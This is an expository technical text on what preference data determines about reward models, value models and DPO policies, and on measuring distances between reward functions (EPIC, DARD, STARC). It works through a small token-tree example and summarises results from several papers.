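The closed form averages over the reference policy's continuations, so changing the reference policy changes the soft values. Suppose the new reference also chooses A or B with equal probability as the first token, but writes 0 after A only 1 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, the soft value of A falls from 0.931 to 0.540, below B's 0.6, because forcing the 0 now requires far more divergence from the reference. The optimal probability of A drops from 0.965 to 0.35.

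This affects methods that train a small model and use its log-ratios to steer a larger one. They multiply the larger model's next-token probabilities by a power of π_small/π_ref, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that this amounts to weighting by the small model's soft advantage. In the example, the transferred weights would keep A at 0.965 and lose 0.086 of the penalised objective. The loss need not be large, since Mudgal and colleagues report that their value model also helped a base model it had not been trained with. Its size depends on how differently the two models finish the same partial answer.

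The total over a whole answer does transfer, because it equals r(x, y) minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Changing the reference policy or β doesn't change the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. A developer can therefore sum the log-ratios of an old DPO model and use the result as the reward in a new run with a different reference policy. The individual log-ratios would be wrong as weights on single tokens.

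The same issue arises when a value model is trained on answers from a policy other than the reference policy. If the behaviour policy μ wrote the continuations, the closed form gives soft values for a KL penalty towards μ. With the dataset in which an expert wrote half the answers and a coin-tosser wrote the other half, the soft value of A at β = 0.1 is 0.982 instead of 0.931, and its probability is 0.978. The simplest remedy is to sample the value model's training data from the reference policy.

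Some training methods change the reference policy during the run. Zhang's method penalises divergence from the checkpoint that generated the data, so the soft values change with each new checkpoint. Moving the reference also weakens the penalty. If a policy is optimised exactly at β = 0.1, and then again with the result as the new reference, each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) twice. The final policy is the same as one from a single run at β = 0.05.

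The choice of reference also explains why the log-ratios of preferred and rejected answers can both fall during DPO training while the gap between them widens. Rafailov and colleagues observed this with a reference fine-tuned on the preferred answers, which is a common choice. Averaged over the reference policy's own answers, β times the log-ratio equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which starts at zero and must fall as the policy changes. In the example, this average ends at −0.315. A falling average log-ratio is therefore not evidence that the policy has lost the objective.

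## Checking what the preference data can determine

A developer can train a reward model, a value model or a DPO policy on the same comparisons between finished answers. The comparisons determine some of the numbers these models output, and the rest depend on the training method. Swapping one model for another is risky when a later step relies on a number that the data didn't determine.

### Data sources and uses

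Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to check this. They treat a data source as a function f, which takes a reward function R and returns the unlimited data that R would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards belong to the same equivalence class, and no amount of this data can separate them. A use of the reward, such as computing an optimal policy, is a function g with classes of its own. The source suffices for the use if

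f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

which means that each class of the source lies inside a single class of the use. In the running example, a bare ranking of the four answers suffices for finding the best one. It does not suffice for ordering policies, as lowering the B answers to 0.4 showed.

The table gives their main results. Φ is a potential that equals zero where an episode ends, and k is any constant. The last column gives each result for text when only answers to the same prompt are compared.

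| What one observes | Changes to the reward that it can't detect | What remains open on the token tree |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function (ordinary, optimal or soft) | Any with the same average over next states: E[R₂] = E[R₁] | Nothing |
| Advantages, or a soft policy | The same, plus shaping: γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Credit between tokens, and one constant per prompt |
| All optimal policies | Any for which some Ψ satisfies E[R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly for the optimal actions | All but the best ways to finish each partial answer |
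| Total rewards of whole episodes | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start | Credit between tokens |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with Φ = k at the start | Credit between tokens, and one constant per prompt |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole episodes | At least shaping with Φ = k at the start, and positive scaling | All but the ranking of each prompt's answers |
| Choices between lotteries over episodes | Shaping with Φ = k at the start, and positive scaling | Credit between tokens, one constant per prompt, and the scale |

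A soft policy here gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its advantage or soft Q value, at a known temperature. The KL-penalised optimum is a soft policy, so noisy comparisons provide exactly the information needed to determine it, provided β and the reference policy are known. The lottery result applies to the ordering of policies because every distribution over answers is a policy on the token tree.

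Skalse and colleagues assume endless processes with a discount below 1, so their proofs don't directly cover text. In text, Q and its policy determine the reward, because the next state is certain. This means r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), and V(s′) can be calculated from Q and the policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove the soft version, a one-to-one match between per-token rewards and optimal soft Q-functions. A language model's raw outputs don't identify Q, because adding the same number to the output for every next token leaves the policy unchanged.

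Noisy comparisons determine more about the scores than noiseless ones. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer A0 to B0 60 per cent of the time, and only a gap of 0.4 between the scores produces that frequency, whereas annotators who never err prefer A0 every time, whatever the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends on the exact form of the noise.

Inferring the reward gap from preferences also requires knowing how noisy the annotators are. If they were twice as consistent, they would prefer A0 69 per cent of the time, and a reward model that assumed the standard noise would learn a gap of 0.8. So the scale of a learned reward depends partly on how much annotators agree. If they agree more about mathematics than about poetry, a single β lets the policy move further from the reference on mathematics, even when the differences in quality between answers are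 the same.

Example answers written by people provide as much information as noisy comparisons if the writer follows the KL-penalised optimum for a known β, but a writer who always gives the best answer shows only which answer that is. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier work by Cao and colleagues (2021), who assumed a demonstrator that maximises entropy along with reward and showed that demonstrations in several environments leave less ambiguity than demonstrations in one. Skalse and colleagues also point to Kim and colleagues (2021), who studied particular classes of task. Text doesn't offer a choice of environments in this sense, since adding a token always extends the answer in the same way.

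### Equal totals leave the credit open

Suppose two per-token rewards, r₁ and r₂, give every finished answer to a prompt the same total. Let d = r₂ − r₁, and let Φ(s) be the sum of d over the tokens from the prompt to the partial answer s. Only one path leads to s, so this sum has a single value. Adding the token a to s adds d(s, a) to the sum, which gives

r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ is zero at the prompt because the sum is empty, and at every finished answer because the two rewards have equal totals. The two rewards therefore differ only by potential-based shaping. Conversely, shaping with such a Φ leaves the totals equal because the shaping terms telescope to zero over any finished answer.

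If the totals differ by the same constant c for every answer to the prompt, Φ equals c at every finished answer. Subtracting c from Φ everywhere makes it zero at the finished answers and −c at the prompt, so the difference is still shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for discounted processes, where several paths may lead to the same state.

Here are three per-token rewards for the running example.

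| Per-token reward | A | 0 after A | 1 after A | B | 0 or 1 after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the last token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| From the coin-tosser's values | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| From the optimal policy's values | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.6 | 0 |

Each row gives A0 a total of 1, A1 a total of 0 and each B answer a total of 0.6. But the rows assign the credit for A0 differently: to the second token, to both tokens equally, or to the first. The probability that an annotator prefers one finished answer to another depends only on the totals, so collecting more comparisons would not favour any row over the others.

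The labels determine the totals, but the per-token numbers also depend on a convention. If a developer chooses the coin-tosser's values, each token has one correct number. DPO's log-ratios follow a different convention, the soft advantage for a given β and reference policy. Two value models trained on the same labels can therefore give different numbers for A and both be accurate. Interpreting a map of token credits as evidence that a model has discovered which words annotators liked first requires knowing which policy's continuations the credits are based on.

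### The constant for each prompt

A value model determines the reward if the developer keeps its outputs at finished answers, because those outputs are the scores. Its outputs at unfinished answers alone are not enough. For example, if the policy is equally likely to continue A to A0 or A1, a value of 0.5 for A is consistent with scores of 1 for A0 and 0 for A1, or the reverse.

Advantages sum to r(x, y) − V(x), so they omit the value of the prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt also leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, and no later stage of training can recover it. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object inherits all of that object's ambiguity. A value model trained on the scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model therefore leaves the same constant undetermined.

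Ordinary policy training doesn't need the constant, but other uses do. Suppose a second prompt has four answers that each score 3 less than their counterparts in the running example. Annotators who compare answers to one prompt at a time will choose in the same proportions for both prompts, and policy training should also treat the two alike. But a developer looking for prompts the model handles badly needs to know that the answers to the second are worse. A system that withholds any answer scoring below 0.5 also needs the constant, because it should block one of the four answers to the first prompt and all four answers to the second.

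An alarm on a deployed model's average score has a related weakness. If users start asking different questions, the average can change even when the quality of the answers hasn't, because the new prompts have different constants.

A trained reward model will still output definite numbers for both prompts. The difference between their averages comes from the network's starting weights and how it generalises, and it could change in a second training run on the same comparisons.

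The constant also matters when the policy influences which prompt comes next. This happens in a conversation, because each reply affects what the user writes and the conversation so far is the prompt for the next reply. If a trainer adds up a reward model's scores over the turns, the constants can add different amounts to different conversations. The policy can then gain by steering towards conversations with high constants, so the optimum can change.

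Several kinds of extra data can help fix the constants. Comparisons between answers to different prompts leave only one constant for the whole dataset, though annotators may struggle to compare answers as different as a poem and a proof. An absolute rating of one answer per prompt fixes every score when combined with comparisons within each prompt, though the rating alone gives no information about the other answers. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone when each resolves some ambiguity that the other doesn't.

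A developer could also include "I don't know" as an answer in the comparisons for every prompt and set its score to zero. A positive score for another answer would then mean that annotators tend to prefer it to "I don't know", so zero is a natural threshold for abstaining.

### Targets of +1 and −1

Huang and colleagues report that their value model performed about as well with targets of +1 for chosen answers and −1 for rejected ones as with numerical scores. These targets do not estimate the Bradley-Terry score, however. A network trained by squared error learns the average target, which for a finished answer y is

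2w(y) − 1,

where w(y) is the share of comparisons that y wins against the opponents in the dataset. Under the Bradley-Terry model, w(y) is the average of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) over those opponents y′.

The table compares the scores with the targets from three datasets. In two of them, the annotators never err and each answer is compared with an answer from another model. The averages weight the two possible second tokens equally.

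| Dataset | A0 | A1 | B0 or B1 | Average after A | Average after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Bradley-Terry annotators, opponents from the coin-tosser | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Unerring annotators, opponents scoring 0.8 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unerring annotators, opponents scoring 0.3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With Bradley-Terry annotators, a higher score means a higher win rate as long as all answers to a prompt face the same mix of opponents, so the best answer stays the best. If annotators never make mistakes and the opponents are weak, A0 and the B answers have the same win rate.

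The optimum under a KL penalty changes even in the mildest case. At β = 0.1, the targets from Bradley-Terry annotators give A a probability of 0.77 instead of 0.965. Almost all of this change is due to scale, since the gap between A0 and A1 shrinks from 1 to about 0.475. Reducing β by the same factor restores the probability to 0.965.

This may explain why Huang and colleagues found that the two kinds of target performed alike. Their method normalises the values over each batch, which removes differences in scale. The remaining difference in shape is small when the gaps between scores are small compared with the annotators' noise.

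When the gaps are large, the averages over continuations can change order. B is slightly ahead of A on the original scores. A is ahead against opponents scoring 0.8, because only an excellent answer can beat them. B is far ahead against opponents scoring 0.3, because it always leads to a decent answer, which is enough to win. The value of a partial answer then depends on both the policy that finishes it and the opponents in the dataset.

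The way a dataset pairs its answers can make this worse. If its builders mark the best of several answers as chosen and a random other as rejected, every answer except the best gets −1, however good it is.

The targets also remove any difference in average answer quality between prompts. Each pair contributes one 1 and one −1, so the average over the dataset's answers is zero for every prompt. An accurate value model would therefore give a prompt with only terrible answers the same value as one with only good answers.

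Win rates have two advantages over Bradley-Terry scores. They are defined even when no reward function fits the comparisons, which can happen when annotators disagree and the majority prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A. They are also bounded, so, like the log σ transformation that Wang and colleagues apply, they reward a policy less for small differences between excellent answers.

If the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, a developer who knows how the dataset's builders paired the answers can convert the win rates of finished answers back into scores, up to a constant. This conversion doesn't work on the average win rates of partial answers, because an average win rate doesn't determine an average score. The developer therefore has to convert the win rates of finished answers before training the value model on partial answers.

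### If people judge by regret

Labels for partial answers could determine how to divide credit between tokens. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of segments determine every reward exactly if they include single steps and empty segments. But the proof assumes that people judge a segment by the reward inside it. In the example, A and B have both earned nothing so far, so annotators who judged this way would choose between them at random. Annotators would prefer A 60 per cent of the time if they imagined the best continuation, but only 47.5 per cent of the time if they imagined the coin-tosser's continuations.

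Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, study annotators who imagine the best continuation. In their regret model, people compare how far each segment falls short of optimal behaviour. With deterministic transitions, the regret of a segment is

V*(start) − (reward in the segment + V*(end)),

where V* is the optimal value function. This equals minus the sum of the segment's optimal advantages. One of their illustrations has an agent that pays 1 for each move. Two segments both cost 2, but one heads for the goal and has no regret, while the other has a regret of 4. Most people would presumably prefer the segment that heads for the goal.

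The two models of judgement agree when annotators compare finished answers to the same prompt, because V* at the start is the same for both answers and V* at the end is zero, so only the total rewards differ. A developer who collects only such comparisons can't tell from them which model is right, and doesn't need to know. The difference matters when annotators label steps, partial answers or single turns of a conversation.

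If people judge segments by regret and a developer fits a per-step reward in the usual way, the fitted function estimates the optimal advantage A*. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact A* as a reward preserves the optimal policies. A* is the true reward shaped with V* as the potential, so without discounting it also preserves the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Using A* to weight next tokens directly would not produce that policy, because A* isn't a soft advantage.

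A learned estimate of A* can be off by a constant, because adding a constant to every step doesn't change the predicted choices when all the segments in a dataset have the same length. But if the estimate is used as a reward, the constant adds a bonus or penalty for each step that an episode continues. Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, with preferences simulated from the regret model. They compared a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated advantage to one that is optimal when the estimate is used as the reward.

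The two policies performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total explained the result in 73 of those. If some loop (a path back to the same state) had a positive total, the policy trained on the estimate as a reward never finished. If every loop had a negative total, it always finished. This helped or hurt depending on whether the task called for finishing. When Knox and colleagues shifted the estimates so that the best action in every state scored zero, the difference between the two policies disappeared. They advise against this shift in practice because it could change the optimal policies if people actually judge by reward.

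They prefer to add zero-reward steps to the end of short episodes, which determines the constant. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest estimated advantages closer to zero, but not to zero. With 100,000 noiseless preferences, a standard algorithm learned faster when it used the estimated advantages as rewards than when it used the true reward, and faster still with the exact advantages.

In text, padding can have a similar effect. Suppose a per-token model adds a stray constant of 0.05 to each token's score. The two-token answer A0 then totals 1.1, and a B answer padded to 11 tokens totals 1.15. Comparisons between finished answers of different lengths determine the constant, because changing it would change the predicted choices.

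Knox and colleagues also apply the regret model to chat systems, treating a whole reply as one action. Developers typically train a reward model on comparisons of single replies, then have the policy maximise the score of each reply rather than the total over the conversation. This ignores everything that happens later if the scores are immediate rewards, but it is best for the whole conversation if they are optimal advantages. An annotator who prefers a clarifying question to a hasty answer may well be judging replies by their advantage. In earlier work, Knox and others found that the regret model fitted human preferences better than the standard model. The newer experiments use simulated preferences, so they do not test how people judge unfinished text.

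### What a finite sample teaches

Unlimited comparisons would determine the gap between A0 and B0 exactly. Annotators would have to compare the two answers about 420 times to measure the gap of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1. At β = 0.1, an error of that size still changes the policy's odds of choosing one answer over the other by a factor of 2.7. Real datasets rarely contain the same answer twice, so a network has to infer most scores from similar answers. Some quantities are easier to infer than others, even when the data in principle determine them equally well.

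Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine this difference in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They note that a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and that sampling new answers from the policy adds none. They prove that RLHF and DPO give the same optimal policy if the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum in each case. Huang and colleagues argue similarly that pretraining a value model is equivalent to training a reward model first.

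In experiments, however, the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts by both routes, using the same data, starting model and DPO algorithm. The offline version trained directly on the human comparisons. For the online version, they sampled 25 answers per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes. A round of online training, with no new human data, also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

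They also compared three ways of scoring answers, using networks of the same size. One network output a single number for the finished answer, another summed the log-probabilities of the tokens, and a third summed DPO's log-ratios. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was highest for the single number and lowest for the log-ratios. The order was the same when they used each model to pick the best of many sampled answers.

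Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples. In their maze example, a model can learn a reward just from seeing that people prefer paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall. Learning a policy directly from the comparisons requires data about which way to turn at every junction. Reinforcement learning can work out the turns from the reward, which takes computation but no further labels.

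If their explanation is right, the benefit of online training should vanish when writing is as easy as judging. For two-word summaries, online training gained only about 1 point. It gave no improvement when they replaced the human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. A model has to know the reference summary to judge by that measure, and once it does, writing the summary is trivial. Reward models much smaller than the policy also ranked samples about as well as larger ones, as expected if judging is simple. Tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the gain did not seem to come merely from having more samples.

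These results matter for value models because exact soft Q values give the optimal policy directly, whereas getting it from a reward requires reinforcement learning or an equivalent calculation. Swamy and colleagues conclude that learning Q from comparisons is as hard as learning the policy. So a value model that would be equivalent to a reward model with unlimited data can still need many more comparisons to become accurate.

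The evidence is less direct for a model that predicts the values of a fixed behaviour policy. This model has to predict how that policy would finish an answer and how good the result would be, but it doesn't have to find the best continuation. Swamy and colleagues did not test this kind of model. Huang and colleagues found that their value model did about as well overall on a preference benchmark as an ordinary reward model trained on the same data.

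When comparisons are scarce, it is safer to fit the reward model first and then train the value model on many answers that the reward model has scored. The extra answers require computing time rather than annotators' time. Huang and colleagues got comparable results from +1 and −1 targets, but every answer in their dataset already had a numerical rating, so their results aren't strong evidence against this approach.

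## Measuring the distance between the old signal and the new one

A reward model and a frozen value model fitted to finite data will differ on some inputs, and a developer needs to know how much harm the difference could do. A reward distance summarizes this in one number. It should be zero when the two signals differ only in ways that don't change how policies rank, such as shaping, and large when a policy can do well on one signal but badly on the other.

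*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances when a dataset contains ground-truth rewards, which developers rarely have. A swap nearly meets this condition because the aim is to test whether the new signal preserves the old objective. The old reward model therefore serves as the ground truth, and it can score any finished answer.

### Why plain numerical difference misleads

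The obvious measure is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two rewards at every token. The table shows this distance for three replacements for the reward in the running example. Two, value differences and raw Q, use the coin-tosser's exact values. The last uses a value model that scores only the finished answers and scores them inaccurately, giving 0.7 to A0, 0.2 to A1 and 0.75 to each B answer.

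| Reward | A | B | 0 after A | 1 after A | 0 or 1 after B | L2 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Value differences | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Raw Q after each token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Misjudged scores | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The distance ranks these replacements in the wrong order. It is largest for value differences, which are harmless, and smallest for the misjudged scores, the only replacement that changes the best answer.

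*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem is general. Multiplying a reward by a large constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it orders policies. Conversely, a reward shrunk to a hundredth of its size is close to its own negative, at a distance of 0.026 in the example, but the two order all policies in opposite ways. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes the same objection to earlier work that measured errors in inferred rewards by L2 distance.

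A developer could instead train a policy on the new signal and score it with the old one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and lists its drawbacks. Training the policy takes a lot of compute, and a poor result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead. If users prefer A to B to C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent will still choose A, and the error will appear only when A is unavailable.

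### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first distance that avoids both problems, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC replaces each reward with a standard form shared by all its shaped versions, removes the scale, and then compares the results. Later distances keep these three steps.

EPIC's standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

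where the capital letters are random states and actions, all drawn independently. To see how shaping cancels, raise the potential of s by 1. The reward for leaving s falls by 1, but so does the average reward for leaving s, R(s, A, S′), which the formula subtracts. The potential of s′ cancels against the next term in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

EPIC's other two steps are to compute the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and to convert ρ into the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance ranges from 0, for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, to 1, for opposite rewards.

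The result is a pseudometric, so it obeys the triangle inequality. If the reward model is within 0.1 of what people want and the value model is within 0.05 of the reward model, the value model is within 0.15 of what people want.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for rewards R_A and R_B. Using π_B in place of π_A loses at most

16 · K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

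of R_A, where ‖R_A‖₂ is the size of the reward. K measures coverage. At every time step, neither optimal policy may make any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does.

The bound is of little use for text. Its denominator is zero without discounting, although Gleave and colleagues expect the result to extend to that case under further conditions. Even if it does, K is a problem because, for uniform coverage, they can guarantee only that K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 500 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰⁰ states.

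EPIC also needs rewards for transitions that can't happen, because it draws the current and next states independently. The running example has seven states and two tokens, which makes 98 combinations of state, token and next state, only six of which can occur. The other 92 include jumping from B to A0. Gleave and colleagues chose independent draws so that the distance would still be valid if the environment changed. This protection is unnecessary for text, because its transitions never change.

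### DARD

A learned reward's output for an impossible transition is arbitrary, because nothing like it appeared in training. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to draw the next states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

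Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The comparison step is the same as EPIC's.

The last term still pairs states from different branches. If s is the prompt and s′ is A, then S′ may be B while S″ is A0, so the formula again uses the reward for jumping from B to A0. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this and found the resulting errors small in their tests.

Skalse and colleagues raise more basic objections. The last term in DARD's standard form depends on s and s′ jointly, in a way that a difference of potentials can't, so the standard form isn't a shaped version of the original reward and may order policies differently. Wulfe and colleagues prove that shaping doesn't change the distance, but they give no bound on regret. DARD can also assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that agree on every possible transition.

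Wulfe and colleagues also report that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when all the transitions near a state have similar rewards. This matters for text because a reward model that gives a reward only at the last token creates this situation throughout the rest of the answer.

### STARC and the advantage function

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances. Each member combines a standard form c, a norm n that measures size, and a measure m of the distance between the rescaled results:

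d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂))).

The standard form must be linear, and two rewards must share it exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes that preserve the average reward over the next states that can follow each action. In text, only one next state can follow each token, so rewards for impossible transitions don't affect the standard form. A standard form that is zero everywhere stays as it is.

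The simplest standard form that Skalse and colleagues give uses the value function of a fixed policy π:

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s).

"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" defines value-adjusted levelling, which replaces the reward R(s, a, s') with the expected value of R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s') − V^π(s) over next states s'. The expected value of the first two terms is Q^π(s, a), so the result is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the advantage function of π. The advantage is therefore a standard form of the reward, with V^π as the potential. This is why a training loop that sums a fixed policy's advantages as rewards preserves the ordering of policies, in agreement with the performance difference lemma.

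The developer can standardise the two rewards under any fixed policy, but has to use the same one for both. Suppose one value model contains the optimal policy's advantages in the running example and another contains the coin-tosser's. Rescaling the two sets of advantages and comparing them directly gives a distance of 0.86. If the developer instead treats each set as a reward and standardises both under the coin-tosser, the distance is zero, which is correct because they are shaped versions of the same reward.

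### Soundness and completeness

Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected total under R₁ and R₂. Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if some constant U exists such that, whenever R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the true reward lost in moving from π₁ to π₂, when π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ under the substitute reward. The bracket is the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, so the bound limits the loss as a fraction of that gap. It holds for every such pair of policies, which matters because training often stops before reaching the optimum.

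A distance is complete if the reverse also holds. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards R₁ and R₂, we can find policies π₁ and π₂ where π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ under R₂ and the loss is at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). This rules out a large distance when no regret is possible. The distance must also be zero when neither reward distinguishes between any policies.

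Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies alike. Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, but these constants can be large and depend on the environment.

EPIC is neither sound nor complete by these definitions. The proof that it isn't sound starts with two rewards that are exact opposites on possible transitions. It scales both down and adds the same large component to each, in a part of the reward that doesn't affect any policy, such as the rewards for impossible jumps in text. If the opposing components make up 1 per cent of each reward's size, the EPIC distance is about 0.01, even though the best policy for one reward is the worst for the other.

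This is consistent with EPIC's bound, which multiplies the distance by the size of the reward. That size includes the large useless component, so the bound allows a loss many times greater than the reward at stake.

Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same reward and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem because its distance depends on the environment.

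### The example

The table shows the three steps for the running example, with the coin-tosser (the uniform policy) as the fixed policy and L2 for both the size and the distance. Each vector lists the numbers for A, B, 0 after A and 1 after A, in that order. The numbers for the tokens after B are zero throughout.

| Reward | Standard form | Size | Standard form divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|
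| Original | (−0.05, 0.05, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.711 | (−0.070, 0.070, 0.704, −0.704) |
| Value differences | (−0.05, 0.05, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.711 | (−0.070, 0.070, 0.704, −0.704) |
| Raw Q | (−0.1, 0.1, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.721 | (−0.139, 0.139, 0.693, −0.693) |
| Misjudged scores | (−0.15, 0.15, 0.25, −0.25) | 0.412 | (−0.364, 0.364, 0.606, −0.606) |

The second number for raw Q is its reward for B (0.6) plus the 0.6 of reward still to come, minus the prompt's average total of 1.1. This gives 0.1, twice the original figure, because raw Q counts the first token's value twice.

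The next table shows the distances alongside the regret. Regret at the optimum is the loss from choosing the answer that scores highest under the new signal. Worst-case regret is the largest loss from switching between policies when the switch does not lower the score under the new signal.

| Replacement | STARC distance | Regret at the optimum | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value differences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
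| Raw Q | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Misjudged scores | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

With raw Q, A0 is still the best answer. But a policy that starts with A and then writes 0 seven times in ten has a true score of 0.7 and a raw-Q total of 1.2. A policy that always writes B has the same raw-Q total but a true score of 0.6. Training on raw Q could drift from the first policy to the second, lowering the true score by 0.1. The low distance also depends on all the answers having two tokens, since raw Q favours longer answers.

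The distance tracks worst-case regret rather than regret at the optimum. If the misjudging model scored the B answers at 0.69 instead of 0.75, A0 would again score highest and regret at the optimum would drop from 0.4 to zero. The distance would fall only to 0.35, and worst-case regret only to 0.38.

The close match between distance and worst-case regret here is a coincidence. A reward with all signs reversed would have a distance of 2 and a worst-case regret of 1. The distances also depend on the choices made at each step. Using the optimal policy as the fixed policy, instead of the coin-tosser, changes the two non-zero distances to 0.09 and 0.48. Skalse and Abate use the smallest possible standard form and halve the result, which would give 0.04 and 0.19. So a threshold from one paper can't be applied to a distance calculated with different choices in another.

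On a token tree we can work out a constant for the soundness bound. An answer of T tokens uses T entries of the vector, so its total under the two rescaled rewards differs by at most √T times the distance d. Each of the two policies can be misjudged by that much. Undoing the rescaling gives a worst-case regret of at most

2√T · n · d,

where n is the size of the original reward's standard form. In the example this is about twice the distance, or 0.20 for raw Q and 0.88 for the misjudged scores, roughly double the true figures.

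### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair, they computed regret, which is how much an optimal policy for one reward loses under the other, as a share of the available reward, and averaged the two directions. The table gives the correlation between regret and several of the measures, all using L2 norms.

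| Standard form | Rescaled? | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.304 |
| None | yes | 0.618 |
| EPIC | yes | 0.778 |
| DARD | yes | 0.782 |
| STARC (advantage of the uniform policy) | yes | 0.856 |
| STARC (advantage of the uniform policy) | no | 0.146 |

Removing shaping and removing scale both help a great deal, though the exact figures depend on the rewards Skalse and colleagues generated, many of which they randomly rescaled or shaped. The choice of norm also matters. STARC's correlation rose to 0.873 with L1 norms, which add up absolute differences, while one combination of norms cut EPIC's to 0.052.

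STARC's lead over EPIC may be weak evidence of how the two compare on text. The environments had random transitions, where averaging over next states matters. When Skalse and colleagues skipped that averaging but weighted each transition by its probability, their best result was 0.876, the highest in the experiment. In text, a developer who includes only transitions that can occur gets both the averaging and the weighting.

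Experiments by Wulfe and colleagues show how impossible transitions can distort the measured distance between rewards. In one, an agent crosses a space full of bouncing balls. They built a reward that matched a shaped version of the true one on every possible transition and returned noise elsewhere. A policy trained on it did as well as one trained on the shaped reward. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than one fitted to reward labels (0.165 against 0.182), but the policy trained on it had a return of only 33, against 82 for the other. Under DARD the two rewards were ranked correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050.

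Estimating a distance from samples introduces another error. Skalse and colleagues also sampled in the Reacher environment to estimate STARC distances from the true reward to several others. A shaped version of the true reward was estimated at 0.90, although its real distance is zero. A reward with a second, less important target was estimated at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the reversed reward at 1.71. The order is right, but the numbers are far from their real values. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise can only add to a sum of absolute differences. A distance of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, so if the noise in the two estimates was independent and equally strong, it made up about 40 per cent of the variance in each.

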